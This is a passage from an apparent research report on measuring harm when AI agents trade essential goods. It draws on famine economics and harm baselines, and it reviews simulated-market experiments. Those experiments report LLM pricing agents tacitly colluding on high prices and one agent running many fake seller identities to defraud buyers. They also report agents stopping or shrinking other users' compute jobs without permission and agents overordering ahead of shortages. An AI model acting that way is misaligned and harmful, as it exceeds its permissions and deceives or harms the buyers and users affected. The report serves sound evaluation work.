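The records from Matlab fit this pattern. Between 1974 and 1976, a 1% fall in the amount of rice that a farm worker's wage could buy was associated with about 0.55% more deaths. When Ravallion left out the famine months, the figure fell to 0.29% and was barely distinguishable from zero. Wages seem to have had a strong effect on deaths only when people were already close to starvation. The data cover one area over three years, when disease was also spreading, so they cannot establish the exact shape of the curve. Studies of malnutrition in ordinary times also find that the risk of death rises sharply among the most undernourished.

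The same reasoning applies to changes over time, which makes a seasonal average price misleading. If grain in the district costs 65 rupees throughout a season, a labourer eats about 460 g every day. If it costs 50 rupees for half the season and 80 for the other half, the average price is still 65 and the labourer's average intake is higher, at almost 490 g, but all 40,000 labourers spend half the season below the floor. Whether the unsteady price kills more people depends on how sharply the survival curve bends. For someone who spends a fixed income entirely on food, Ravallion shows that price swings around an unchanged average reduce the chance of survival if

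−*x* *s*″(*x*) / *s*′(*x*) > 2,

where *x* is the amount eaten, *s*(*x*) is the chance of survival, and *s*′ and *s*″ are its first and second derivatives. Ravallion's simulations of famines in South India in 1877 and in Bangladesh suggest that real populations met this condition, because steadier prices would have reduced deaths even with the same average price. Agents that make prices more volatile could therefore cause deaths without raising the average price at all.

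The rule that equal shares save lives has exceptions. Even at rest, a body needs a minimum amount of energy. If a village has too little food to give everyone that minimum, equal shares could kill everyone, while unequal shares would save some. Ravallion conjectures that families facing this choice might explain some of the high death rates among children and the elderly. People's needs also differ, so an equal split may not minimise deaths even when food is less scarce.

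These differences also cast doubt on the floor itself. Ravallion considers it too simple to assume that a single amount of food separates life from death, because people vary in constitution and exposure to disease. In the invented district, lowering the floor from 400 g to 350 g would reduce the headcount from 40,000 to zero. Real labourers do not all eat the same amount, so a real headcount would change more gradually, but a tester could still understate the harm by choosing a low floor. Reporting the headcount at several floors guards against this. Adding up each person's predicted risk of death would avoid the need for a floor, but most of the data for predicting that risk come from ordinary times, and the risk may rise much more steeply as food intake falls in a famine.

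Hunger may also lead to more hunger. In a model by Carraro that Ravallion describes, people who eat too little become too weak to earn their next meals. They recover from a moderate shock, but a slightly larger one starts a decline that ends in starvation. Ravallion knew of no study that had tested for such a tipping point. If the tipping point exists, two price spikes of almost the same size could have very different results. A count of person-days would miss the difference because it treats the first hungry day and the fiftieth alike.

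### The objection that a price change only moves money

Many economists would question whether the labourers' loss counts as a harm to society. A trader who bids up the price of grain affects other people only through the price, unlike a factory that pollutes a river and directly damages the people downstream. Economists call such a price effect a pecuniary externality. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, set out the traditional view that these effects do not make a competitive market inefficient. On this view, sellers gain whatever buyers lose by paying more, and adjusting to a small price change causes little loss because people were already making the best choices they could.

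The objection is sensible. A baker who opens a shop with lower prices takes income from the baker next door, and a test that counted every such loss as harm would classify competition as harmful.

In the grain district, sellers receive 18 rupees more for the 600 g that a labourer used to eat, while the labourer loses about 14 rupees of consumer surplus. If the traders value the stored grain at what they paid for it, the district has a net gain of about 3.9 rupees per labourer, or 156,000 rupees a day, even though 40,000 labourers are eating less than they need.

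The cancelling depends on conditions that food markets in poor regions rarely meet. The price change must be small, which a 60% rise is not. More importantly, markets must be complete, meaning people can insure in advance against every event that might affect them. Ravallion observes that famine-prone economies generally have no market in contracts for future grain, and that many famine victims would have lived if they could have borrowed freely at market rates. Greenwald and Stiglitz show why these missing markets matter with a model in which households store a good today without knowing tomorrow's prices. Their combined storage affects those prices, but each household takes them as given.

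Suppose the price of grain rises by Δ*p* in a future shortage. Household *h* buys *x* kilograms in the shortage, with *x* negative if it sells, and would pay *m* rupees today for one extra rupee then. In today's money, the price rise costs all households together

Σ *mₕ* *xₕ* Δ*p*.

Every purchase is someone else's sale, so the *x* terms add up to zero, and if *m* is the same for everyone, so does the whole sum. Complete insurance markets would make *m* the same, because people who valued money in a shortage more highly would buy insurance from people who valued it less. Without those markets, the sum is generally not zero. If the chance of a shortage is one in ten, a trader who does not mind risk would pay 0.1 rupees today for a rupee in the shortage, while a labourer who expects to go hungry might pay 0.3. When the price rises from 50 to 80 rupees, the labourer pays the trader an extra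 11.25 rupees a day for the 375 g they still buy. At those valuations, this costs the labourer about 3.4 of today's rupees and gives the trader about 1.1, so both could have done better by agreeing in advance to prevent the rise.

Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off in such an economy. Lee and Zeckhauser had already stated the point in the title of their 1982 paper, *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. The result means that price changes can't be presumed harmless, but not every price change is harmful. By the same formula, an agent that lowered the price during a shortage would produce a real gain.

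People can also starve in an efficient market. Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient if nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Textbook proofs that competitive markets are efficient assume that everyone could survive without trading, which is untrue of a landless labourer. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, dropped this assumption and found that the efficiency results still hold, but some people may die in the efficient outcome.

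Their example is a farming economy in which growing a unit of grain takes fixed amounts of land and labour. Suppose there are 100 farmers, 30 of them landless. The land can produce 1.6 times what everyone needs to survive, but needs only 80 workers. Competition for jobs pushes the wage down until a full day's work buys bare subsistence. Ten of the landless find work and the other 20 starve, while the 70 landowners eat on average more than twice what they need. The outcome is Pareto efficient because feeding the 20 would take grain from the landowners. A tax on land rent, shared equally among everyone, could keep all 100 alive.

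Coles and Hammond infer that the Pareto criterion is ethically inadequate without a further judgement about distribution or extreme poverty. The subsistence floor can supply that judgement. A price change then counts as harm when it pushes people below the floor or further below it, but not when it only moves money between people who remain above it. The labourers' lost grain would count as harm, but the second baker's lost income would not. The rule is deliberately narrow and does not cover a family that stays above the floor by selling its last cow, so a tester needs to watch for such sales separately.

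### Choosing the baseline

To say that agents harmed the labourers is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this comparison into a formula. The evaluator chooses a default action that the agent could have taken instead, and the harm to a person is

E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))].

*U* measures how well off the person is, and E is the average over what might have happened under the default, given what the evaluator observed. Swapping the two *U* terms gives the benefit. Because the formula ignores negative values, a benefit in one possible case does not cancel a harm in another.

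*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it leaves them below that level and some alternative would have led to a better outcome (the full definition has a subtler test of causation). Their example is a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips, the default includes a tip, so the customer has harmed the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the customer has only failed to benefit the waiter. Similarly, an agent that allocates rations harms a family if it ends a ration they have relied on for years, but may not harm them if it declines to start a new one.

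A later paper by the same authors, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, gives the amount of harm as

max(0, min(*d*, *U*(alternative)) − *U*(actual)),

where *d* is the default level. For essential goods, the subsistence floor is a natural choice of *d*.

The grain district shows how much the choice of baseline matters. If nobody had stored grain, the labourers would have kept eating 600 g. Human traders with the same forecast might have panicked and stored ten tonnes a day, which would have left the labourers 350 g. A better-behaved agent might have stored six tonnes and left them 450 g. The table measures well-being in grams of grain and compares each baseline with the 375 g the labourers actually ate.

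| Baseline | Labourer's grain in the baseline | Harm by the formula of Richens and colleagues | Harm with the floor as the default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No storage | 600 g | 225 g | 25 g |
| Human traders | 350 g | 0 | 0 |
| Better-behaved agent | 450 g | 75 g | 25 g |

The labourers get 25 g more with the agents than with human traders, so the agents have not harmed them by that comparison. But the agents have pushed 40,000 people below the floor who would have stayed above it with a better-behaved agent.

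A baseline without grain storage is usually the wrong one, because stored grain can save lives later. Any comparison should therefore run to the end of the season and count the meals the stored grain provides.

Doing nothing is also a poor default because the harm of withholding help then doesn't count. In a medical example from Beckers and colleagues, if the default is to leave patients untreated, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. By the same reasoning, an agent in charge of an emergency grain reserve could release no grain during a famine and be counted as harming nobody.

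Comparing agents with human traders shows whether replacing people with agents made matters worse, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to permit the agents. However, this baseline does not count the harm when agents repeat human mistakes. Agents that hoarded exactly as traders did in Bangladesh in 1974 would score zero for harm even if people starved. For a developer who could have built a better-behaved agent, that agent is the right comparison, provided that the evaluator specifies one that was feasible at the time, since every real agent would look harmful next to one with perfect foresight. Reporting the results against both human traders and a feasible better agent takes little extra work and prevents a developer from choosing the more flattering baseline.

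The formula in *Quantifying Harm* also limits this choice because it takes the largest harm across all available alternatives. If the better-behaved agent was available, the harm to each labourer is 25 g, and the developer cannot reduce that figure by showing that human traders would have done worse. A medical example that both groups of authors discuss also shows the difference. Half of untreated patients die. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%, so each leaves 80% of patients alive. Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment and find that the first harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues also compare the treatments with each other and arrive at 16% and 20%.

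Developers may also argue that their agents prevented something worse. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals one dollar from a man, which stops a second thief from stealing two. Most people would say that the first thief harmed him. They also describe someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, which many people would not call a harm. The two stories have the same causal structure, so no formula can separate them until the evaluator decides whether to give credit for preventing the worse event. The shooter acted only to prevent the worse death. Grain agents that happened to crowd out more reckless human buyers are closer to the thief, unless their owners deployed them to calm the market.

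### Setting gains against losses

Adding up utilities would let a large enough gain to some people justify any loss to others. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. The killing would increase total utility, but adding up harms instead would rule it out, if the default for each person is the course their health is already on. Beckers and colleagues also propose separate thresholds for harm and benefit, with a range between them that counts as neither. Ordinary price movements that leave everyone adequately fed would fit in that range.

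A simple sum of harms can still hide who bears them. Beckers and colleagues therefore suggest listing vulnerable groups in advance and adding a penalty if a group's average harm exceeds the population average by more than a set margin. The labourers' average harm is 25 g and the district's is 10 g, so any margin below 15 g would trigger the penalty. Listing groups by occupation would have worked well in Bengal, where fishermen and share-croppers fared so differently.

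A rule against all offsetting would go too far, because it could stop grain from moving to a famine. Suppose the agents had sent the nine tonnes to a neighbouring district and raised the intake of 60,000 people there from 300 g to 450 g. The number of people below the floor would fall by 60,000 in that district and rise by 40,000 in the other. Richens and colleagues handle such trade-offs by valuing an action at its benefit minus (1 + λ) times its harm, where λ is the degree of harm aversion. If benefit and harm are measured by the number of people affected, the shipment breaks even at λ = 0.5, and anyone more averse to harm would reject it. The shipment compares more favourably when measured by total shortfall, because it removes six tonnes a day and creates one.

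Both calculations compare hunger with hunger. Weighing the labourers' hunger against the sellers' extra income is much harder to defend, because the money does not feed anyone who is short of food unless someone transfers it to them. Even a trade-off between one group's hunger and another's may be avoidable. If the agents had sent eight tonnes instead of nine, the labourers would have eaten 400 g and their neighbours about 433 g, and nobody in either district would have been below the floor.

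## Testing how AI agents behave in small markets

After choosing a measure of harm, a tester has to find out how the agents behave. Researchers have placed agents in small simulated markets and recorded the prices they set, the orders they place and the messages they send. Most of these studies are conduct tests, which score what an agent does in a market rather than what happens to households. The customers are invented, so the results show how agents tend to behave under set conditions and are not observations of real harm.

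### The standard pricing test

Most pricing tests follow a design that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020 for an earlier kind of pricing software. A few sellers each offer a similar product. In every round, each seller sets a price without knowing the others' prices for that round. A demand formula then determines each seller's sales, and every seller learns all the prices and its own sales and profit. The sellers play hundreds of rounds and cannot send messages. Their instructions are to earn the highest long-run profit and do not mention cooperation.

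Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses four sellers. If seller *i* charges *pᵢ*, it sells

*qᵢ* = exp((2 − *pᵢ*)/0.25) / [1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − *pⱼ*)/0.25)].

The 2 is each product's quality, and the 0.25 represents how different the products seem to customers. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the seller's profit is (*pᵢ* − 1)*qᵢ*.

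The sellers' profits can be compared with two benchmarks. At the competitive price of 1.33, no seller can gain by changing its own price while the others keep theirs, and each earns 0.0815 a round. A single owner of all four sellers would charge the monopoly price of 2.05, and each seller would earn 0.2011. High prices are hard to sustain because a seller that cuts its price earns more at first. If three sellers charge 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while each rival's falls to 0.08. In theory, sellers can still keep prices high through tacit collusion, in which they never communicate but each expects a price cut to start a price war.

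The collusion index places the average profit between the two benchmarks:

index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

In markets with four copies of Anthropic's Claude, each seller earned about 0.1765 a round. The index is therefore (0.1765 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.79, which means the sellers captured about 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made.

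Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions are most profitable. After long training in a two-seller market, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level. They punished a rival that undercut them, then returned to the high price. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed that agents built on the language model GPT-4 reached high prices quickly without such training, using only written instructions.

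### Which models keep prices high

Those earlier experiments mostly used copies of the same program or model, but competing shops may buy their pricing tools from different companies. Lee compared single-model markets with mixed ones, using the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds and a short note it had written to itself. Lee ran each of eleven combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the results over the last 50 rounds.

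The last column of the table shows how many runs settled, meaning prices had almost stopped changing. The buyers' index compares consumer surplus with the same two benchmarks, so 1 is the competitive outcome, 0 is monopoly, and a negative value is worse for buyers than monopoly.

| Four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Buyers' index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 | 19 |
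| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 | 2 |
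| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 5 |

The all-GPT market shows why profit alone is a poor measure of harm to buyers. It has the highest average price in the table, yet its collusion index is below zero, which could be mistaken for fierce competition. The GPT agents' prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt both buyers and sellers. Similarly, in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, the agents' opening price. Each seller then earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

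Opening prices explain much of the difference between models. Every Gemini agent started at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds, then almost stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents cut their own prices only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. Prices stayed high largely because the agents had mostly stopped reacting to rivals, whereas in the textbook account of collusion, firms keep prices high because they fear punishment for cutting them.

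Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. Markets with one agent of each model came close to competitive prices, but the pairing of Gemini and Claude had the highest collusion index. Across all runs, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results for individual combinations are also uncertain. Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days, and the index for Gemini and GPT was 0.05 in one batch and 0.65 in the other.

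Blame is harder to assign in the mixed markets. Gemini agents tended to pull the price up, but DeepSeek agents charged slightly less and earned more. In the markets that paired them, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that gap shifted about a quarter of the available monopoly gain from Gemini to DeepSeek. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would have found DeepSeek, which was following the high price that Gemini set.

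### Instructions, memory and rivals

The agents' instructions matter as much as the model. Fish and colleagues used two prompts to instruct agents to seek the highest long-run profit. One added a warning against undermining profitability, while the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices were above the competitive level under both, but much higher with the warning. To check whether the agents' reasoning affected their prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and found that prices rose when they restarted the market.

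*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the prompt about protecting profits, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the prompt about exploring. Few runs came near the monopoly price, so the effect of the wording carried over to DeepSeek-V3.1 better than the price level did.

The wording of the agents' instructions also changed prices in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), where GPT-5.1 set prices for expert services whose quality buyers could not judge. When sellers competed, agents told to pursue their own interest charged 8 for each of two treatments, while agents told to favour efficiency charged 2 for one and 6 for the other.

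A tester also has to copy how the seller connects the model to the market. In the experiments in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), the products were identical and the cheaper seller took every sale, so competition should have driven the price down to cost. Agents that saw a full record of past rounds and set a price every round kept prices well above cost. Agents that saw a summary, and every 25 or 50 rounds chose a spread of prices to draw from, moved their prices close to cost.

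The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market with slightly different products. Choosing a spread of prices made little difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, lowered prices most. The researchers ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely, so the size of the effects is uncertain. But an audit of only the model and its prompt would have missed the features that affected prices most.

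Other results suggest that AI sellers won't always push prices up. Bichler and colleagues also paired seven conventional learning programs in every combination, and prices ended near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings after ten million rounds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that differences between sellers can bring high prices down. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents that both aimed at long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. This gap fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, to 7% when one had less access to market data, and to between 2% and 8% when the rival was a Q-learning program. It remained at 21% when larger and smaller models were mixed.

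The number of sellers mattered too. In the same study, three agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more, and five charged 3% more. This fits the usual expectation that collusion is harder in larger groups, but the exact numbers do not transfer to other markets. For example, Lee's four Claude agents charged over 40% more than the competitive price with a different demand formula.

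Simple prohibitions have had mixed results. In Garra's experiment, a written warning reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Charging the agents for expected legal damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that priced at random had the strongest effect. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. However, Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a written ban did not. Developers who present a prompt instruction as a safeguard should therefore test it on the deployed system.

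### Price collapse and sellers with many identities

Agents can also set prices too low for their own firms to survive. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes a simulated market called The Crash, in which five firms sell one good for 365 days. Each day the firms buy stock at 1 a unit and set a price. Each customer compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm starts with 500 in cash, pays 2 a day in fixed costs, and leaves the market permanently if its cash falls below zero.

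When customers compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash (87%) went bankrupt. Prices fell below cost, most firms closed, and the survivors then raised their price to 3.4 times cost. With GPT 5.4, 10 of 15 firms (67%) failed, and the final price was 3.7 times cost. None of the 15 firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and their price settled at about 1.9 times cost. The 15 firms for each model come from only three runs.

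Better price comparison made the market less stable. When each customer could compare all five firms, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five were instructed to keep their prices above cost. Undercutting may explain only part of this, because firms can also lose money on unsold stock. The simulation also taxes 5% of each firm's cash every day, which makes it hard to save for bad days. A tester who copies this design should rerun it without the tax to find out how many failures come from the agents' pricing.

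The Crash seems to contradict the pricing tests, in which agents kept prices high. One possible reason is that the firms in The Crash saw only three past days, while Lee's agents saw twenty rounds. Another is that customers in The Crash always buy from the cheapest firm they see, so a tiny price difference can decide a sale. The models also differed, so we cannot tell from these results how much each difference mattered.

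Karten and colleagues' other market, The Lemon Market, tests deception. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers, and a single dishonest agent controls several of the sellers. The agent advertises poor cars as good ones and gives each of its sellers a different writing style. When bad reviews ruin a seller's reputation, the agent drops that identity and opens a new one. When the agent controlled three sellers, the fraud took less than 5% of sales revenue. When it controlled nine, the fraud took between 10% and 17%, and buyers made about 40% fewer bids. Instructions to check prices against the claimed quality cut the fraudulent share by about 30% in a market where the agent controlled six sellers.

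Used cars are not an essential good, but agents with many identities could also get around purchase limits on essential goods during a shortage. If a pharmacy allows one box of medicine per customer, a buyer who can pose as a hundred customers can buy a hundred boxes. These experiments did not test that case.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market stable. In The Crash, the survival rate of its untrained competitors rose from 0% to 68%. The trained model also ranked first of 20 on the Economic Alignment Score, a single number that combines stability, honesty, welfare and profit. But the score measures welfare as the share of the market that survives, and no part of it measures whether customers could afford the good, so a high score is weak evidence that agents are safe for poor buyers.

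### Shopping agents and bargaining

Agents that buy for consumers can cause harm if sellers learn how to influence them. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated six sellers, a shopping platform and an AI shopping agent. The platform decided how much sellers' payments counted in the product ranking, and the sellers chose how much to pay and how manipulative to make their descriptions. The shopping agent favoured products near the top of the list and responded to badges and persuasive wording.

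Across 100 trials, consumer surplus fell by 37.1% when the platform and the sellers both learned to exploit these weaknesses. It fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned, and rose by 9.6% when only the sellers did, because sellers of good products earned more and could spend more on promoting them. Affonso calls the combined effect vertical tacit collusion, because a platform and its sellers harm buyers together without any agreement.

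The simulation contained no language models. The platform and the sellers were Q-learning programs, and the shopping agent was a fixed formula that Affonso based on earlier measurements of models' biases. In one of these measurements, Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. Without this preference for high positions, most of the harm disappeared. The result therefore depends on how strong this bias still is in current shopping agents, which a tester can check by shuffling the order of the products.

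When agents deal with other agents, speed can matter more than quality. Affonso reports that in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from 2025, shopping agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. Agents with this tendency would favour large suppliers with automated sales systems over a smallholder who answers messages in the evening.

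Scarcity may also make agents' dealings less honest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that agents with little stock had 58% higher odds of sending a misaligned message. This evidence is fragile because an AI judge labelled the messages, and with two other judges the increase fell to between 31% and 36%, too small to distinguish from chance. According to Karten and colleagues, leading models in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending businesses, exploited monopoly positions and effectively formed price cartels.

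### Sharing a clinic's calendar

Access to a service can depend on agents that don't set prices. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways for agents to serve several users who share a resource. Either each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another, or a single agent served everyone. The study covered 77 scenarios and up to five models.

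The scenario closest to an essential service is a fully booked clinic. Patients with urgent problems contact it during the morning, and each needs an appointment before a deadline. To make room, an agent must move a routine patient to another time and tell them. The test counts a success only if the urgent patient gets the appointment and the routine patient gets a new one. Each scenario has 17 to 52 callers, and each patient's details are spread over several calls.

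| Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76% | 68% |

Missing information was only part of the problem, since in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 failed an urgent patient, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Its agents often booked the patient for a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5's agents often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. Opus 5 did better when its agents could not message one another and relied on shared patient notes.

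The gap disappeared when the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts from other callers, and complete the booking before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, better than a single agent without those instructions. This is encouraging for a clinic that writes the rules for its own system, but less helpful where patients bring agents from different companies and nobody can instruct them all.

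In another scenario, agents working for different researchers shared a limited computing budget. Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result when one agent served everyone, but 30% when each researcher had their own agent. Many agents in large groups did nothing. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually had a higher total score, but the users whose jobs were cut did worse.

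The study has no human baseline, so it does not establish that separate agents would do worse than a clinic's human receptionists.

Identical agents can also crowd onto the same resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that had to choose between two services, A and B, without seeing one another's choices. The group could finish eight jobs if it used both. After the agents learned that a job had succeeded at A, they sometimes all chose A and left B idle. Each agent responded sensibly to the same news, as the grain traders did in the opening example, but the group would have finished more jobs if each had chosen at random with suitable odds.

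### Buying ahead of a shortage

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) comes closest to testing for hoarding. It simulated a supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, each run by a separate agent using the same model. On day 11, a typhoon warning gave a 50% chance that the import port would close. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. If the port closed, it stayed shut for three days.

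Under the benchmark rule, the importer adds its expected loss of supply to its target stock. A closure would cut the importer's supply by about 12 units, so at a 50% chance of closure it should add 6 units. The other companies need no reserve of their own. The table compares the agents' extra orders with those of a chain that follows this rule, in runs where the update raised the risk. The last two columns compare expected costs with and without the warnings over ten patterns of customer demand.

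| Model | Extra orders relative to the benchmark | Cost added by the warnings | Demand patterns in which cost rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times | 17 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | 26 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | 169 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | 62 | 10 of 10 |

Three of the four models ordered far more than the risk justified. Even the retailer and wholesaler stocked up, which drew goods away from the importer just before it might need them. When an update lowered the risk, the benchmark chain cut its orders, but Sol, Opus and Sonnet still ordered more than usual. Even when the port closed, the warnings did not reduce average costs for any model. The added cost was statistically clear only for Opus and Sonnet.

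The excess orders resemble the overreaction to flood reports that Ravallion inferred from rice prices in Bangladesh. Joo and colleagues set the true chance of a closure themselves, so they could measure the excess directly. The same method would work for a test with grain or medicine.

However, the extra orders in this experiment did not deprive anyone outside the supply chain of goods. The factory could produce any amount, no other buyers competed for the goods, and the experiment had no prices. The researchers counted what storage and delayed orders cost the four companies. In a real shortage, the same behaviour could leave a poorer buyer with nothing, but the experiment cannot show how often that would happen.

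*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market for an essential good. Language models played drug manufacturers, a single buyer for all the hospitals, and the US drug regulator. According to Joo and colleagues, stockpiling more than doubled when the regulator issued alerts before it had confirmed a shortage, while total supply hardly changed. The models stood in for human firms, so the simulation tested the regulator's policy rather than AI purchasing agents. Because the hospitals shared one buyer, one hospital could not take another's supply.

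Tests of this kind need repeated runs. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents ran a supply chain for 12 rounds, and some games included a fire at the supplier's plant. All three models tested turned small changes in customer demand into large swings in orders, mainly because they ordered nothing for several rounds and then a lot at once. When Amar reran the same games with GPT-6 Luna, the size of the swings at one company differed by a factor of up to 17 between runs. With three games per condition, the apparent effect of the fire on this model changed completely.

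Orders and stocks are better evidence of hoarding than the agents' messages. In Amar's study, a keyword search flagged five messages as possible hoarding, but all of them proved harmless when read, including one from a supplier explaining that it was slowing production. The order records were also misleading at first, because the software recorded failed calls to a model as orders of zero, which made technical faults look like decisions.

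### People, stocks and time

These tests provide little information about who goes without the product. Lee's demand formula treats customers who buy nothing as preferring to keep their money. They make up 1.7% of customers at the competitive price, 23.7% at the monopoly price, and about 93% at 3.00, where prices froze in four all-Gemini runs. If the product were insulin, this share would matter far more than the sellers' profit. A tester could report it from existing runs, but it would be a poor substitute for the headcount below the floor. These customers have no wages or needs, so the formula cannot distinguish people who no longer want the product from people who can't afford it.

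Few of these tests include both inventory and prices. Lee's sellers hold no inventory, and the companies in the typhoon test have inventory but no prices. Firms in The Crash have both, but they can always buy more at the same price, so one firm's stockpile never causes a shortage for another. A proper test of hoarding would need a fixed supply, a price that rises as agents buy, and several buyers with different budgets. It should also run until the agents have sold what they stored.

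The markets are also small. Most pricing tests have two to five sellers, and even the clinic had at most 52 agents. Researchers cannot simply scale these results up to larger markets, because adding sellers reduced high prices in one experiment, while adding agents made coordination worse in another. Separate runs also do not show what happens when thousands of firms in different markets receive the same forecast from the same model.

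Someone who runs only a short test can mistake the start of a disaster for a benefit. While the firms in The Crash were undercutting one another, customers paid less than cost, and a tester who stopped then would have recorded a gain for the poor. By the end of the year, a fixed sum bought about 43% less from the surviving Gemini firms than from the Claude firms, which had never charged such low prices and had all stayed in business.

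## Simulating the path from agents' trades to households

Tests in small markets measure only prices, orders and company profits. To estimate how many people go hungry, a tester has to put the AI agents in a simulated economy with a limited harvest, warehouses, roads, and households that get their food in different ways. The tester runs this economy twice for each season, once with the agents and once without, and compares how many people fall below subsistence level in each run.

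Nobody seems to have built the whole test yet, although researchers have published most of its parts. The closest work is a simulation of drug shortages by Cui and colleagues, who compared it with 51 real shortages in the United States. But it tests a regulator's policy rather than AI agents, and its final output is the size of the shortage, so it does not show which patients went without medicine.

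### Building the simulation

The tester first chooses an essential good, a region and a period. The good should take up a large share of poor households' spending and have few substitutes, and the period should last until the agents have sold everything they stored. The tester also sets the subsistence floor and one or two alternatives before seeing any results.

The next step is to model the households, grouped by how they obtain the good. In the grain district, the 40,000 labourers who buy grain with cash wages would form one group, and families who grow their own would form another. Each group needs a size, an income, a stock of food at home and a rule for what it buys when prices change. *Analyzing nutritional impacts of price and income related shocks in Malawi* (Harttgen, Klasen and Rischke, 2016) used a simple simulation of this kind to estimate how changes in food prices and incomes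 would affect households' entitlements to food. *AgentEconomist* (2026) describes a simulated economy in which households start from survey data on real families, and wages and employment respond to events. A test needs to model how wages respond because food prices explain only part of a famine such as Bangladesh's in 1974.

The supply side needs producers, storage, transport and trade links. *Conditional effects of cross-product substitution on systemic risk* (2026) models how a country responds to a failed harvest. The country first draws on its reserves, then switches to other foods, then exports less and imports more. Its people eat less only if these steps don't cover the shortfall. The model stops at national consumption, so a tester would have to divide any remaining shortfall among household groups. *Investigating Wheat Price with a Multi-Agent Model* (2018) simulates how the world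 wheat price forms and applies the model to Russia's 2010 export ban.

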